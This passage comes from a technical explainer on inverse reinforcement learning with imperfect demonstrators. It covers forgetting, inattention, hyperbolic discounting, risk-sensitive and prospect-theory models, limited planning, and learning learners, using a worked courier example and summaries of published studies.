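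Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain this path in their own words. Many said that the walker didn't know the shop was closed. The three most common categories of explanation were also the three that the model scored highest. This is evidence that people interpret each other's behaviour in roughly the way the model does, but it doesn't show that the inferred preferences are correct, since the walker was fictional. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority.

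A demonstrator's ignorance of the situation can show up in the data. Suppose the courier's alley is icy on one morning in four, with a 40% chance of a fall, and safe otherwise. The average risk is still 10%. A courier with β = 1 and w = 36.1 who can't tell the mornings apart will take the short route on 80% of both kinds. From the icy mornings alone, an observer who assumes that β = 1 and that the courier sees the ice will infer that w is 3.614/0.4, or 9.0. The safe mornings show that at least one of these assumptions is wrong, because a courier with β = 1 who knew they were safe would take the short route on more than 99% of them. However, a careless courier with β = 0.277 who doesn't mind falling would produce the same record.

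When the situation changes over time, the observer has to track the person's beliefs at each step. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a general formula that multiplies, at each step, the probability of the action given the person's belief and goal, the probability of the next state given that action, and the probability of the next belief given that state. The number of possible histories grows quickly, so the paper simplifies the problem by assuming that the person always knows the true state.

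### Forgetting

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, instead model people whose beliefs are wrong because they forget. A simulated person has a remembered history h̃ of observations and actions, which a random process can corrupt at each step:

h̃ₜ ~ f(h̃ₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁; θ).

Here oₜ is the newest observation, aₜ₋₁ is the last action, and θ sets how bad the person's memory is. The person applies Bayes' rule to the remembered history as if it were accurate, then acts on the resulting belief. Because an old memory may have changed, the person must recompute the belief from the whole remembered history, whereas someone with perfect memory could update their previous belief with each new observation.

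Zhu and colleagues tested the model in a T-shaped maze. The simulated person can look at an object in a room at the bottom, then must walk to whichever of two exits has the same object. At each step, every memory of having seen the object goes blank with probability θ. With θ = 0, the person looks once and walks to the correct exit. At 0.4 they take several looks, at 0.7 they go back to check, and at 1 they guess without looking. An observer who assumed perfect memory might conclude that someone who returned to the room liked being there.

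To estimate θ, Zhu and colleagues use nested particle filtering. The program keeps a set of candidate values of θ, each with its own sample of possible remembered histories. After each action by the person, the program does the following:

1. It updates every remembered history using the memory process for its value of θ.
2. It computes the belief that each history implies.
3. It looks up how probable the observed action would be for someone with that belief and that θ.
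4. It gives more weight to the histories, and to the values of θ, that made the action more probable.

The average error in θ fell by 90% in the first 45 steps and reached 0.009 after 100 steps, on a scale from 0 to 1. These results are good, but the conditions were favourable. The simulated people followed exactly the model that the program assumed, and the program knew the maze, its rewards and the form of forgetting. Zhu and colleagues say that their memory model is probably too simple for real people.

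Forgetting could explain the courier's false belief. Someone who remembers four out of five falls as ordinary trips would estimate a 10% risk as 2%, and would underestimate the risk on every other street by the same factor. The order of the courier's choices might reveal this error, though a count of them can't. If the memory of a fall fades gradually, the courier will avoid the short route after falling and then slowly return to it, which an accurate courier with a smaller w has no reason to do.

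### Not noticing

The courier may also know the risk but not think of it when setting out. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, study such cases using value-guided construal. According to this theory from cognitive science, people plan with a simplified picture of the situation, or construal, that includes only some of its objects. The value of a construal C is

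VOR(C) = V(π_C) − |C|.

Here π_C is the plan that would be best if only the objects in C existed, V(π_C) is how well that plan does in the real situation, and |C| is the number of objects in C. A driver planning to overtake should therefore pay attention to a car in the passing lane but not to one parked at the roadside.

Banerjee and colleagues add biases towards noticing or ignoring particular kinds of object. The probability of a construal is then

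P(C) ∝ exp( VOR(C) + Σ λᵢ φᵢ(C) ),

where φᵢ(C) is the number of objects of type i in C. A negative λᵢ means that the person tends to overlook objects of that type. The person picks a construal at the start and keeps to it. The observer, who knows the reward, looks for the biases that make the observed behaviour most probable.

The first experiment used 1,000 simulated drivers on small grids with ice, traffic cones and parked cars. The method recovered the drivers' biases about ice and cones well, but was less accurate for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that most drivers noticed the cars whatever their bias, and the bias therefore had little effect on their behaviour.

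Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether ordinary IRL could describe a driver who tends to ignore ice. They gave it the true reward and let it fit the amount of noise, the discount factor and bonuses for driving on ice. The resulting policy was noisier than the real driver, sometimes missed the goal, and mostly used one of two ice patches that the driver had used about equally. A more flexible reward could have fitted better, so the poor fit suggests a wrong demonstrator model only if the observer has good reasons to restrict the reward.

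For a more realistic test, Banerjee and colleagues chose ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded vehicle movements. A trained program drove one car, while the other vehicles followed their recorded paths. On each drive, the program could see only one other vehicle, which it selected according to its biases. The method had to infer these biases from the program's driving. It reliably recovered three biases about the relative motion of vehicles from 80 nine-second drives, or 12 minutes of driving. This shows that the computation is feasible in complex scenes, but the method has not yet been tested on human drivers.

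The observer knew the reward in all of these tests. When the reward is unknown, attention and reward are hard to separate, as in the courier example. Suppose w is 80 and the courier always takes the route that looks better. A courier who notices the slippery patch takes the long route, which is better by 3, but incurs a penalty of 1 for attention. Noticing is therefore better than ignoring by 2, and an unbiased courier would notice the patch on 88% of trips. A bias of λ = −3.39 reduces this to 20%, which produces the same eight short trips in ten.

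Every w above 50 fits the record with a suitable bias, but no w below 50 does, because a courier who minds falls that little would take the short route whether or not they noticed the patch. Assuming Boltzmann rationality with accurate beliefs led to the opposite conclusion, that w is below 50 for any positive β.

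## What if the demonstrator discounts the future or weighs risk differently?

Two couriers with accurate beliefs and the same dislike of falling can still choose different routes. The harm from a fall is unlikely and would come later than the minutes saved, so the choice also depends on how each courier weighs risk and delay. The models described so far hold both weights fixed.

### Discounting that leads to reversals

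The usual weight for a reward t steps ahead, γ^t, is exponential discounting. Its main rival is hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps ahead the weight

1 / (1 + kt),

where k sets how steeply the person discounts. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, cite a long line of behavioural research suggesting that this formula describes people better.

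Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with a choice between $100 and $110 a day later. If k = 1 per day, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth 110/2 = 55. But $110 in 31 days is worth 110/32 = 3.44, more than the 100/31 = 3.23 for $100 in 30 days. Someone who plans to wait for the larger sum will therefore change their mind on day 30. An exponential discounter never does this, because an extra day multiplies the value by the same γ however far off the reward is. Exponential discounting is the only rule that avoids all such reversals, a result that goes back to Strotz in 1955.

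Suppose the courier has k = 1 per week and feels the harm of a fall one week later. Discounting then halves the harm, so the short route seems better by 5 − 0.05w. At β = 1, taking it on 80% of trips still implies a difference of 1.386, so w = 3.614/0.05 = 72.3, twice the original estimate.

Exponential discounting that halved the harm would give the same w. To tell the two apart, the employer could ask the courier to book some routes two weeks ahead. For a hyperbolic discounter, the 5 minutes saved would then count as 5/3 = 1.67, and the expected harm of 7.23 as 7.23/4 = 1.81. This courier would book the short route on only about 47% of trips, compared with 80% when choosing on the day. An exponential discounter would choose less consistently when booking ahead, but would still pick the short route more than half the time, however early the booking.

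### Naive and sophisticated planners

The effect of a reversal on behaviour depends on whether the person anticipates it. In Skalse and Abate's example, a person can join a gym (reward −1), then exercise (−16), and then enjoy being fit (+30). With k = 1 per step, the whole plan is initially worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home, worth 0. After joining, however, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

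A naive agent doesn't foresee this change, so it joins the gym and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home, so it never joins. Skalse and Abate also define a resolute agent, which sticks to its original plan and exercises. Foresight alone doesn't solve the problem, since the sophisticated agent saves the membership fee but still misses the benefit of exercising. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) makes the same point, and reports extensive evidence that both naive and sophisticated reasoning matter in different contexts. The study is theoretical, so it doesn't establish which type an observer should assume for a given person.

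Evans and colleagues build both types into their planner. Seen from d steps earlier, the value of an action is

Q_d(s, a) = R(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[ Q_{d+1}(s', a') ],

and the agent's actual choices follow the exponential formula with Q_0. The types differ only in how they predict their next action a'. A naive agent predicts that it will choose by Q_{d+1}, as if its future self still weighed everything from today's standpoint. A sophisticated agent predicts that it will choose by Q_0, which is correct. The observer infers k and the type of planner together with the person's preferences and beliefs.

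In one example, Alice walks towards a vegetarian cafe but ends up in a donut shop on the way, although an identical donut shop was closer to where she started. Neither a preference for donuts nor one for the cafe explains this path without a lot of noise. It can be explained if Alice is naive, because she could have set out for the cafe and then given in to temptation. Her path then implies that she values the cafe more than donuts, but not by enough to resist them.

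Evans and colleagues compared such inferences with people's. When participants knew that Alice had accurate beliefs and had seen her choose the cafe before, they rated temptation as the best explanation. When 31 other people explained the same path without this background, false beliefs and ordinary preferences scored higher than temptation.

In another test, an agent chose donuts twice and the cafe once. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts, while the model of Evans and colleagues gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the cafe. Of 50 participants, 54% also thought the agent preferred the cafe. This agreement only weakly supports the model, because an even split is within the reported margin of error of 7 percentage points.

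### What behaviour reveals about a hyperbolic discounter

Skalse and Abate work out how much an observer with unlimited data could learn about the reward. They put the naive and sophisticated Q-values into the Boltzmann formula and assume that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. The behaviour then determines the reward up to a version of potential shaping adapted to each type of planner. Unlike ordinary shaping, this version has no simple formula, so one must compute the new reward backwards from the end of the episode.

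This ambiguity matters more than it does under the standard models. Suppose a naive agent likes signing up for things, so joining the gym gives it +1. Exercising gives it −1 and has no later benefit. This agent behaves exactly like the original one at any β, because for both agents joining looks better than going home by 1 at the start, and exercising looks worse than going home by 1 afterwards. Without discounting, exercising gains 14 under the original reward and loses 1 under the new one, so an adviser can't tell from the agent's behavior whether to encourage it to exercise.

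Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. In any environment where some choice affects the chance of reaching a later non-terminal state, for every true reward there is another reward that produces the same behaviour but has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting, unless γ equals the weight the demonstrator gives to the next step. A similar result holds whenever the machine's planner and the demonstrator use different weights for the next step.

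The theorem is an obstacle to learning a hyperbolic discounter's reward and then optimising it without the hyperbolic discounting. However, the theorem allows rewards of any form, and an observer who can rule out pleasure in signing up can exclude the rival above. Even when w is the only unknown in the reward, as it is for the courier, the observer must know how steeply the courier discounts, because the observer can infer only the product of w and h, the discount factor on the harm, from the courier's choices.

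### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

A courier may also weigh a 10% chance of a fall as more than a tenth of a fall. One way to describe this is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost in the worst share α of cases. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, give the definition for a cost Z with a continuous distribution:

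CVaR_α(Z) = E[ Z | Z ≥ v ],

where v is the level that Z exceeds with probability α. At α = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst case.

Suppose the courier considers only the worst 20% of outcomes. On the short route, half of these are falls, so the courier weighs a fall as if its chance were 50%. The short route is then better by 5 − 0.5w, and at β = 1 the courier's record implies w = 3.614/0.5 = 7.2.

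When the chance of a fall is below 20%, this courier behaves exactly like a risk-neutral one with w = 36.1, but the two behave differently at larger risks. If an alley saves 9 minutes and has a 30% chance of a fall, the worst 20% of outcomes are all falls. The risk-averse courier therefore weighs the 9 minutes saved against a penalty of 7.2 minutes and enters the alley about 85% of the time. The risk-neutral courier uses a penalty of 10.8 minutes and enters about 14% of the time.

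CVaR is one of the coherent risk measures, which satisfy four conditions:

- A cost that is never higher than another is never riskier.
- Adding a certain cost raises the risk by exactly that amount.
- Multiplying a cost by a positive number multiplies its risk by the same number.
- Two costs together are no riskier than the sum of their separate risks.

Every coherent risk measure is equivalent to taking the highest expected cost over some set of probability distributions. If the set contains only the true distribution, the person is risk-neutral. If it contains all distributions, the person prepares for the worst. For CVaR at 20%, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than five times as likely as it really is.

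This form also covers people who dislike not knowing the odds. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mix, whichever colour wins. No single belief about the unknown mix explains preferring the known urn for both colours, but people will prefer it for both if they judge each bet by the worst mix they consider possible.

### Estimating risk attitudes from driving

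Singh and colleagues infer the set of distributions from single decisions with known costs by starting with every possible distribution and using each observed choice to rule some out. For sequences of decisions with unknown costs, they fit the cost weights and the set together. They use the exponential choice formula with the risk-sensitive cost in place of the expected cost. This extends work by Majumdar and colleagues, who tested a simpler version on a simpler driving game.

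Ten people drove a simulated car and had to follow a lead car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the lead car did nothing, accelerated or braked, each with a 30% chance, or changed lanes with a 10% chance. Singh and colleagues fitted their model to one minute of each person's driving and tested it on another. Compared with a risk-neutral maximum entropy model, it reduced the error in the predicted distance between the cars for all ten people, by 3% to 22% and about 11% on average.

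The improvement was largest for a driver who stayed about six car lengths back. For a driver who stayed about three lengths back, the error fell by only 2.6%. These are held-out predictions, so the gain doesn't come merely from fitting more parameters. The fitted set for the more cautious driver put the chance that the leader would brake at roughly 50% to 85%, far above the true 30%. But nobody told the drivers the probabilities, so this range may reflect a false belief about how often the leader braked rather than an attitude to risk.

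### Prospect theory in robotics

Cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics, distorts both rewards and probabilities. A gain of size x counts as x^a, and a loss of size x as −λx^b. The exponents lie between 0 and 1, and λ is above 1 for someone who minds losses more than they value equal gains. A probability p counts as

p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c),

where a c below 1 exaggerates small probabilities and shrinks large ones. With c = 0.7, for example, 10% counts as about 17% and 90% as about 78%. If the courier distorts probabilities in this way but not the sizes of losses, the record implies w = 21.5 at β = 1.

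In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) put these distorted values into the Boltzmann formula so that robots could predict people better. They asked 30 people online to imagine approaching a yellow light in a rental car. Stopping meant a late fee, and running a red light meant a $500 ticket. Most chose to stop even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, which made accelerating better on average. Boltzmann rationality can't predict that most people will choose the worse of two options, so the prospect-theory model fitted these choices much better. When stopping was also the better choice on average, the two models did equally well.

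In another experiment, people stacked cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points, and an unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time. In the laboratory, ten people built the stable tower in 75% of trials. They finished faster when the robot used the prospect-theory model, because the robot reached for the cup they wanted less often.

Kwon and colleagues describe these choices as suboptimal, but the stable tower was worth only 1 point less than the unstable one's average of 21. In an online version of the task, they also scored both models on the same choices they had used to fit them, which favours the model with more parameters. Since they gave the robot the rewards, neither experiment tests whether prospect theory helps to infer an unknown reward.

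### Separating the task from the attitude to risk

Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, use a reward r for the task and a separate utility function U for the person's attitude to risk. The demonstrator maximises

E[ U( Σ r ) ],

where the sum is the total reward of an episode. If U is a straight line, the person is risk-neutral. If it flattens as the total grows, they are risk-averse.

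Under this model, the best action can depend on how much reward the person has already collected. Someone with €1,000 in hand may take a gamble that pays €150 or nothing, while someone with no money takes a certain €50. A standard Boltzmann policy depends only on the current state, so it cannot represent this dependence unless the state includes the money collected. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 laboratory members what they would do at each point in a five-step problem, and ten gave answers that depended on their earnings so far. This is evidence that history matters, though other models could also explain their answers.

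Lazzati and Metelli assume that the observer knows the reward r and needs to infer only U. Even then, many utility functions can fit behaviour in one environment but lead to different actions in another. They prove that an observer who saw all the optimal policies in every possible environment would be able to identify U, but no real observer can see all of these. Inferring r and U together is harder still. In the courier example, every fall is equally bad, so a w of 36.1 could mean that a fall loses the courier 20 minutes, which the courier counts as 36.1 because they especially dislike large losses.

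Singh and colleagues object to expected utility as a description of people, citing economist Matthew Rabin's result that even slight risk aversion over moderate stakes implies implausibly strong risk aversion over large ones. Expected utility also can't explain the preferences about the two urns. However, it separates the task from the person's attitude to risk, so an observer can apply that attitude to a new task. More recent methods, such as *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025), use the whole distribution of returns, which contains information about risk that an average leaves out.

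### Is the weighting an error or a preference?

A machine that has learned how the courier weighs delay and risk could keep that weighting when it advises the courier, or remove it and optimise the average undiscounted outcome.

| Assumed courier | Inferred w | Advantage of the short route, weighting kept | Advantage, weighting removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, no discounting | 36.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
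| Delay halves the harm | 72.3 | 1.4 | −2.2 |
| Counts only the worst 20% | 7.2 | 1.4 | 4.3 |

Keeping the weighting always gives 1.4, because the courier's choices determine that number. Removing it reverses the advice for the courier who discounts the harm. For the risk-averse courier, keeping and removing the weighting lead to different advice on other routes. For example, another short route that saved only 3 minutes at the same 10% risk would be worse by 0.6 with the weighting and better by 2.3 without it.

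The best argument for removing the weighting is that people often reject it themselves. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value. The gym member likewise abandons a plan they made knowing the full costs.

Risk aversion can also conflict with a person's own standard. Suppose the risk-averse courier makes 250 trips a year on the pair of routes that differ by 3 minutes. Always taking the short route would save 750 minutes before counting falls. In the worst fifth of years, the courier would fall about 32 times on average and lose about 230 minutes. The courier rejects the short route only because they apply the worst-20% rule to each trip separately. Applied to the whole year, the same rule would favor the short route by about 520 minutes.

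The best argument for keeping the weighting is that the chance of a bad outcome can matter to a person in itself. Someone who prefers a certain 20 points to a 20% chance of 105 isn't necessarily making a mistake, and expected utility theory allows this preference. Lazzati and Metelli therefore want a machine to imitate the person's attitude to risk as well as their task. If a car learned from the cautious driver but its designers removed the caution, it would follow other cars more closely than its owner ever chose to. The courier also can't rely on losses averaging out over many trips if a single fall could end their career.

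The case for removing hyperbolic discounting is stronger than the case for removing risk aversion. A hyperbolic discounter wants different things at different times, so keeping the discounting leaves open which moment's preferences the machine should follow. But removing it requires choosing another discount rule, and the courier might have good reasons to care somewhat less about later harm.

Choices on the day can't settle the question, because both sides accept the same account of how the courier chooses, but other behaviour can help. A courier who books the long route in advance and pays to make the booking binding is treating their later preference for the short route as a mistake. If a risk-averse courier sees the yearly figures and still takes the long route, the employer has a reason to treat the caution as a preference.

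## What if the demonstrator plans only a little, is still learning, or is teaching?

A courier who discounts delay or fears risk still works out where each route leads before judging it. Many real problems are too large to plan this way. Rawat and Rust note that a problem with d continuous variables, each cut into N steps, has about N^d states, so ten variables with ten steps each give ten billion. People facing such a problem have to plan without working out every outcome, and their mistakes depend on how hard the planning is as well as on how much is at stake.

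### Planning only part of the way

Suppose the courier is in a hurry on half of all trips and looks no further than the first junction, which comes before the slippery stretch. On those trips the short route seems better by 5. On the others the courier thinks the whole trip through, and the short route seems better by 5 − 0.1w. With β = 1, the probability of taking the short route is

½ × 1/(1 + exp(−5)) + ½ × 1/(1 + exp(−(5 − 0.1w))).

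The first term is 0.497. For the total to reach 0.8, the courier must take the short route on 60.7% of the unhurried trips. The log-odds are then 0.433, which gives w = 45.7 instead of 36.1. If the courier hurries on 80% of trips, the estimate of w rises to 85.9, which makes the long route the better one. The estimate passes 50 when the hurried share is about 61%.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, generalise this calculation. Their model is

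P(a | s) = Σ P(b) × P(a | s; R, b),

where the sum runs over budgets b. A budget is the amount of computation the agent does before acting, such as the number of steps it looks ahead. The observer estimates the reward R and the distribution of budgets P(b) together. Calculating every budget separately would be slow, so Jacob and colleagues use anytime algorithms, which can stop at any point and still give a usable answer. Running one up to the largest budget produces the answers for all the smaller budgets on the way.

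We can't tell a hurried courier from a noisy one by watching trips on only one pair of routes. Jacob and colleagues describe an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one when it can easily find both. When the path to the orange star takes more searching to find, the agent goes to the blue star instead, although the value of taking that path hasn't dropped. Boltzmann rationality can't explain the switch, because its probabilities depend only on the values of the actions. We can therefore recognize limited planning when choices change with the difficulty of the search while the values stay the same.

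The courier's employer could look for this sign in another pair of routes with the same times and risk as the original pair, but with the slippery stretch visible from the depot. The noisy courier would still take the short route on 80% of trips. The hurried courier would drop to taking it on 61%, because seeing the danger would no longer require planning.

Limited planners also keep making some mistakes no matter how bad the consequences are. If the risk beyond the junction were 30%, a noisy courier with w = 36.1 would take the short route on 0.3% of trips, while the hurried courier would still take it on half. A courier who overlooks the slippery patch for lack of attention could make similar mistakes, so it would help to check whether the mistakes disappear when the courier has longer to plan.

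### Turning back, and relying on routines

Someone who plans only part of the way has to plan again later. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model this as a repeated cycle:

1. The agent draws a search budget, the maximum number of states it will examine, from a distribution that favours medium budgets over very small or very large ones.
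2. It searches for a path to its goal, choosing to examine state s next with a probability proportional to exp(−f(s)/ν). Here f(s) is the cost of reaching s plus a rough estimate of the remaining distance, and ν sets how random the search is.
3. When the budget runs out, it follows the path to the last state it selected.
4. It plans again when that path ends or when something unexpected happens.

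The observer keeps a set of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan, and extends a plan only when the demonstrator reaches the end of it. This avoids computing an optimal policy for every goal in advance.

In one of their examples, an agent wants a blue gem behind two locked doors, and each key works only once. It collects one key, sets off, then turns back for a second. Bayesian IRL still rates a different gem as more likely after the agent turns back, because undoing an earlier step is quite likely anyway under Boltzmann noise. The limited-planning model switches to the blue gem, since an agent that has just realised it needs another key would have reason to turn back. The model can even infer the goal from a failed plan, in which the agent uses its only key on the first door and gets stuck at the second.

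Backtracking is another sign of limited planning. A courier who starts down the short route, sees the slippery stretch and returns to take the long one reveals more than one who takes the long route from the start. A record of only the final route loses this information.

People also save effort by relying on familiar routines. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of someone crossing a city who chooses between walking and taking a taxi, without considering a friend's bicycle, which would be faster. An observer who assumes this person planned carefully might conclude that they enjoy sitting in taxis.

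They represent a routine as an option, a term from reinforcement learning for a policy with rules about where it can start and when it stops. Single actions count as one-step options. The demonstrator chooses among all of these with probability

P(o | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, o)),

where Q allows for the demonstrator's own future noise, unlike the optimal Q-value. The observer sees only the actions, so the likelihood has to add up every sequence of options that could have produced them:

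P(actions | R) = Σ P(actions | option sequence) × P(option sequence | R).

A taxi driver who knows the way to work, for instance, may reach a nearby passenger by driving to work first and then turning back one block. This detour is unlikely if the driver makes each choice separately and errs several times, but quite likely if the driver follows a single familiar routine. A stretch of behaviour that recurs across trips with different destinations therefore suggests a routine. The drawback of modelling routines is that the number of possible sequences can grow exponentially with the number of places they lead to.

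### How well do limited-planning models fit people?

Limited-planning models do very well on data from simulated limited planners. Jacob and colleagues simulated five agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits. Their model recovered the five planning budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' actions in new states, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. They attribute the remaining prediction errors to mistakes in the inferred rewards of the exits. So an observer with the right model and nearly the right budgets may still not recover the reward well.

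In a simulated taxi task, Cundy and Filan's method gave the true reward a probability of 0.55 after five trips, while ordinary Bayesian IRL gave it less than 0.03. Under ordinary Bayesian IRL, the true reward's probability fell as more trips were observed. Cundy and Filan's method was not given the driver's routines, only the facts that there were at most three and that each led to one of 16 places.

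The gains on human data are much smaller:

| What the model predicts | Limited-planning model | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Next move in chess | 44.2% | 43.8% |
| Which colour a speaker means, budgets by skill | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Which colour a speaker means, budgets by difficulty | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Target page in Wikispeedia | 66% | 62% |

The first three rows come from Jacob and colleagues. In chess, the budget is the number of positions a player examines, and the comparison model varies how widely players explore instead of how long they search. In the colour task, a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out, and the budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other person will interpret the words. A model with no such reasoning already scored 83.3%, which left little for differences in budget to explain.

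The inferred budgets are more informative than the accuracy figures. In chess, the budget rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move. The procedure fitted each group separately and did not impose this ordering, so the pattern is good evidence that the budget measures something like planning effort. In the colour task, the fitted model implied that the weakest players never reasoned about the listener, while stronger players sometimes did. Neither result tests how well the method infers unknown goals, because everyone in these games was trying to win.

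The last row is closer to that problem, because the observer has to infer where someone is trying to go. Wikispeedia players start at one Wikipedia article and try to reach another by clicking links. Cundy and Filan gave their simulated player routines for reaching the most common pages, such as "United States" and "Europe", and found that about 150 routines fitted best. They tested whether the model could pick the real target over a random page at the same distance, so guessing would score 50%. They left out games where players clicked the back button, which probably removed some of the clearest evidence of limited planning.

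Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked eight people to guess an agent's goal at several points along ten paths. The average guesses correlated at 0.89 with those of the limited-planning model and at 0.51 with those of Bayesian IRL. Like the comparisons with human judgement by Evans and colleagues, this comparison tests how people interpret others, not how they plan. When five people acted as demonstrators, the limited-planning model identified the right goal three quarters of the way through on 79% of maze trips and 73% of tasks stacking letter blocks into words.

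The limited-planning model's accuracy advantage on simulated agents is harder to interpret. In the maze, ordinary Bayesian IRL did no better than chance at picking the goal from three gems, but only because its calculations did not converge. So Zhi-Xuan and colleagues added a version that was given in advance the states the agents would visit. By three quarters of the way through each trajectory, this version ranked the true goal first more often than the limited-planning model in all four domains, although it did worse early on in three of them. The limited-planning model's clearest benefit was speed. In the maze, it averaged 0.86 seconds per step, compared with 154 for ordinary Bayesian IRL.

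### Putting a price on information

So far the limit has been on the search for a plan. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, allow for several kinds of mental effort at once. Their demonstrator maximises

E[total reward] − c₁ I(actions) − c₂ I(model) − c₃ I(beliefs).

Each I is the average of Σ P log(P/P₀), which is zero when the demonstrator's P matches a default P₀ and grows as the two diverge. The first term measures departures from a default way of acting, such as a clinical guideline. The second measures departures from unbiased knowledge of how the world works, and the third measures surprising changes in beliefs about the current situation.

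The first cost leads to the choice rule

P(a) ∝ P₀(a) exp(Q(a)/c₁).

This is the Boltzmann formula with 1/c₁ in place of β, except that it starts from the default instead of an even spread. If the courier's default is to take the short route on 80% of trips, taking it on eight trips out of ten implies that the routes are equally good and w = 50.

The second cost, c₂, determines whether the demonstrator is optimistic or pessimistic. The demonstrator gives a model m of the world a weight proportional to P₀(m) exp(K(m)/c₂), where K(m) is how well things would go if m were true. A small positive c₂ makes the demonstrator optimistic, a very large one makes it neutral, and a negative one makes it pessimistic. Suppose c₂ is 5 and unbiased knowledge makes a 2% and an 18% chance of a fall equally plausible. After choosing the short route, a courier with w = 36.1 would on average estimate the chance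 at 5.8%, and one with w = 72.3 would estimate it at 3.4%. Under this model, unlike models with fixed beliefs, the people who mind falling most also underestimate the risk most.

Jarrett and colleagues describe a broader framework, inverse decision modelling, in which the investigator chooses what to hold fixed and what to infer. Ordinary IRL fixes the demonstrator's biases and infers the reward. The investigator can instead fix a reward that the demonstrator ought to pursue and infer the biases.

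They illustrate this with simulated doctors who can test a patient repeatedly before giving a diagnosis. Each test costs 1 and is right 70% of the time. A correct diagnosis earns 10, and a wrong one loses 36. An unbiased doctor calls the patient ill after three positive tests. One biased doctor does so after two because they read too much into each test. Another reads the tests correctly but also calls the patient ill after two because they require less evidence before stopping.

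Bayesian IRL could not distinguish the two biased doctors. A wrong diagnosis was actually 3.6 times as bad as a correct one was good, but Bayesian IRL inferred a ratio of 2.7 for the first doctor and 2.6 for the second. Both biases therefore looked like less concern about mistakes. The method of Jarrett and colleagues did separate the two biases, but it was given the true reward, so the comparison doesn't show that an observer can recover the bias and the reward together.

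Jarrett and colleagues then applied the method to records of 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease, where doctors decided whether to order a brain scan. The inferred c₂ was 3.86 for patients overall, 601.74 for those with a genetic risk factor, 920.70 for women and 2,265.30 for patients over 75. Larger values mean less optimism, so the doctors acted as if they were more neutral about patients at higher risk. Jarrett and colleagues call such results "as-if" interpretations. These results depend on an assumed reward, which subtracts 1 for a scan and adds 2.5 for reaching 90% certainty. If scans are more burdensome for patients over 75, for example, some of the apparent difference in optimism could reflect that burden instead.

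### Watching someone learn

All of these demonstrators plan in a fixed way. A demonstrator who is still learning changes over time, and those changes are evidence of what they want.

Suppose the courier used to work in an icier town and takes the short route on 20% of trips at first and 30% a month later. An observer who pools equal numbers of trips from the two periods sees 25% and, with β = 1, infers that w is 61. If the observer knows instead that the courier is learning, they see the share rising and infer that w is below 50.

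Jacq and colleagues introduced this problem in 2019 under the name "learning from a learner". They assumed that each new policy improves on the last, for a learner who also values randomness, as in maximum causal entropy. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, object that human learning includes setbacks. They assume instead that the learner changes its policy in the direction that raises its expected reward fastest:

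xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + αₜ Gₜ θ.

Here xₜ is the list of numbers that describe the policy at stage t, and αₜ is the learning rate, or step size. The matrix Gₜ records how much each average feature count would change with a small change in each of those numbers, and θ contains the reward weights. The observer looks for the θ that minimises

Σ ‖ xₜ₊₁ − xₜ − αₜ Gₜ θ ‖²,

which is the total squared gap between the changes that happened and the changes the rule predicts. If the learning rates are known, this is an ordinary least-squares problem with a direct solution, provided the changes contain information about every feature.

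For one pair of routes, let x be the log-odds of the short route and P its current share. One step changes x by α × P(1 − P) × (5 − 0.1w), where α is the learning rate. The rise from 20% to 30% gives α(5 − 0.1w) = 3.37, so w is 16.3 if α is 1 and 33.2 if α is 2. The estimate of w therefore depends on the assumed α, just as it depended on β for a settled courier.

A second pair of routes resolves it. Suppose the courier meets this pair as often as the first, the short route saves 8 minutes at the same risk, and the share of trips on the short route rises from 20% to 49% in the same month. The log-odds rose by 0.54 on the first pair and 1.35 on the second, so (5 − 0.1w)/(8 − 0.1w) = 0.4, which gives w = 30 for any learning rate.

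That answer assumes that learning adjusts the log-odds of the courier's policy. If it adjusts the probabilities directly, the same records give w = 34. The rule also assumes the courier knows which change to its policy is best on average, but a real courier learns from particular trips. Ten short trips have a 35% chance of passing without a fall, and after such a run the courier may drift towards the short route even if w is well above 50.

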